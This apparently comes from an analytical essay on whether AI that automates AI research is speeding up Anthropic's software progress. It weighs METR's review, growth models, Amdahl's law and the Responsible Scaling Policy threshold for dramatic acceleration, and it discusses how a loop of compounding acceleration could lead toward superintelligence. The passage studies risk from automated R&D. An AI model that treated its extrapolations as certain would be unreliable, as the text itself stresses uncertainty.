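The acceleration is also relevant to Cunningham and colleagues' growth-spurt model, in which AI can improve only some of the processes that training needs. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so an extra year of progress would be roughly another tenfold gain. To supply all of that gain, AI would have to be improving processes that make up about nine tenths of the cost. Alternatively, much of the gain could have come from people's own discoveries, such as the advances behind Mythos Preview.

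Training runs don't seem to have slowed Anthropic much either. The Indian Express reports that three internal models completed training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. That is faster than the three months per generation that Eth and Davidson used to illustrate the problem. But if these were three versions of one underlying model, the full cycle could be much longer.

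METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop capabilities from advancing over the next 12 months. This would count against models in which shortages end the acceleration almost immediately. However, METR is not confident in this conclusion, and it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. Thezvi notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of these bottlenecks.

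The finding also applies to a company that keeps buying chips, so it is weak evidence about a software intelligence explosion. A year is also too short to observe limits that appear late in the models, such as the last tasks that only people can do or the size of the economy that pays for the chips.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously, although there are signs that this will soon change. That fits models in which AI automates tasks gradually. It also means that AI can double the speed of progress well before it can do all of AI research.

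### Two explanations with different futures

A 12-fold gain for researchers that makes software progress only three times as fast is what we would expect if something other than labour limits research. But we can't tell from these two figures how strong that limit is. Even if both are correct and ideas have not yet become much harder to find, they fit two quite different models. In one, σ = 1 and labour has a weight of 44 per cent. In the other, research follows Amdahl's law, and 27 per cent of its original time went to steps that AI doesn't speed up.

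| Researchers' gain from AI | Software speed if σ = 1 | Software speed under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 24-fold | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 100-fold | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| No limit | no ceiling | 3.7 |

Under Amdahl's law, Anthropic would already have most of the speed-up it could ever get from faster researchers unless it also shortened the other steps, whereas with σ = 1 most of the speed-up would still be ahead. One per cent more labour now adds 0.44 per cent to research under Amdahl's law and 0.18 per cent with σ = 1. If labour grew in proportion to algorithmic efficiency and the other inputs stayed fixed, progress would keep accelerating only if r were above 2.3 under Amdahl's law and above 5.5 with σ = 1.

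If the researchers' gain doubled once more, the two models' predictions would begin to diverge. Software progress should then become more than a third faster under the first model and about a tenth faster under the second. Anthropic could check this with data it already collects, provided it used a better method than a Slack poll to measure the gain.

### Higher speed and self-sustaining acceleration

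Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company manages the risks of its models, sets its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI automating research. In documents for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's results as showing that the company has already met it.

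In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This threshold is only for speed, so a company could pass it and then stay at twice its old rate for years, or slow down again. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which doubled speed alone does not meet.

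METR's estimate can be combined with Cunningham and colleagues' condition. If AI has made software progress three times as fast, it must have at least tripled research effort. With r = 1, that tripling meets the 15 per cent threshold only if it happened within about seven ECI points. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in less than a year and a half between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, and the newest internal models are probably further ahead. The loop would therefore probably be below the threshold, unless almost all of AI's help came with the last few points. If r were 2, the tripling could have taken up to 14 points, and the loop would be much closer to the threshold.

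Falling research productivity makes even the present speed hard to sustain. Suppose r is 1, labour and experimental compute have equal weight, and both used to triple every year. For software to keep improving at twice its old rate, research effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If labour and compute each kept tripling, the gain each researcher gets from AI would have to grow ninefold every year. That gain would have to grow even faster to sustain the 2.5 to 3 times the old rate that Cotra's first step requires.

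The productivity gain that Anthropic's staff report from using AI has doubled in a few months. Doubling every four months would mean eightfold growth in a year. On the company's rough figures, AI is therefore improving about fast enough to keep software progress at twice its old rate. If the reported gain grew more slowly, progress would slow too, even if each new model still made researchers more productive than the last one did.
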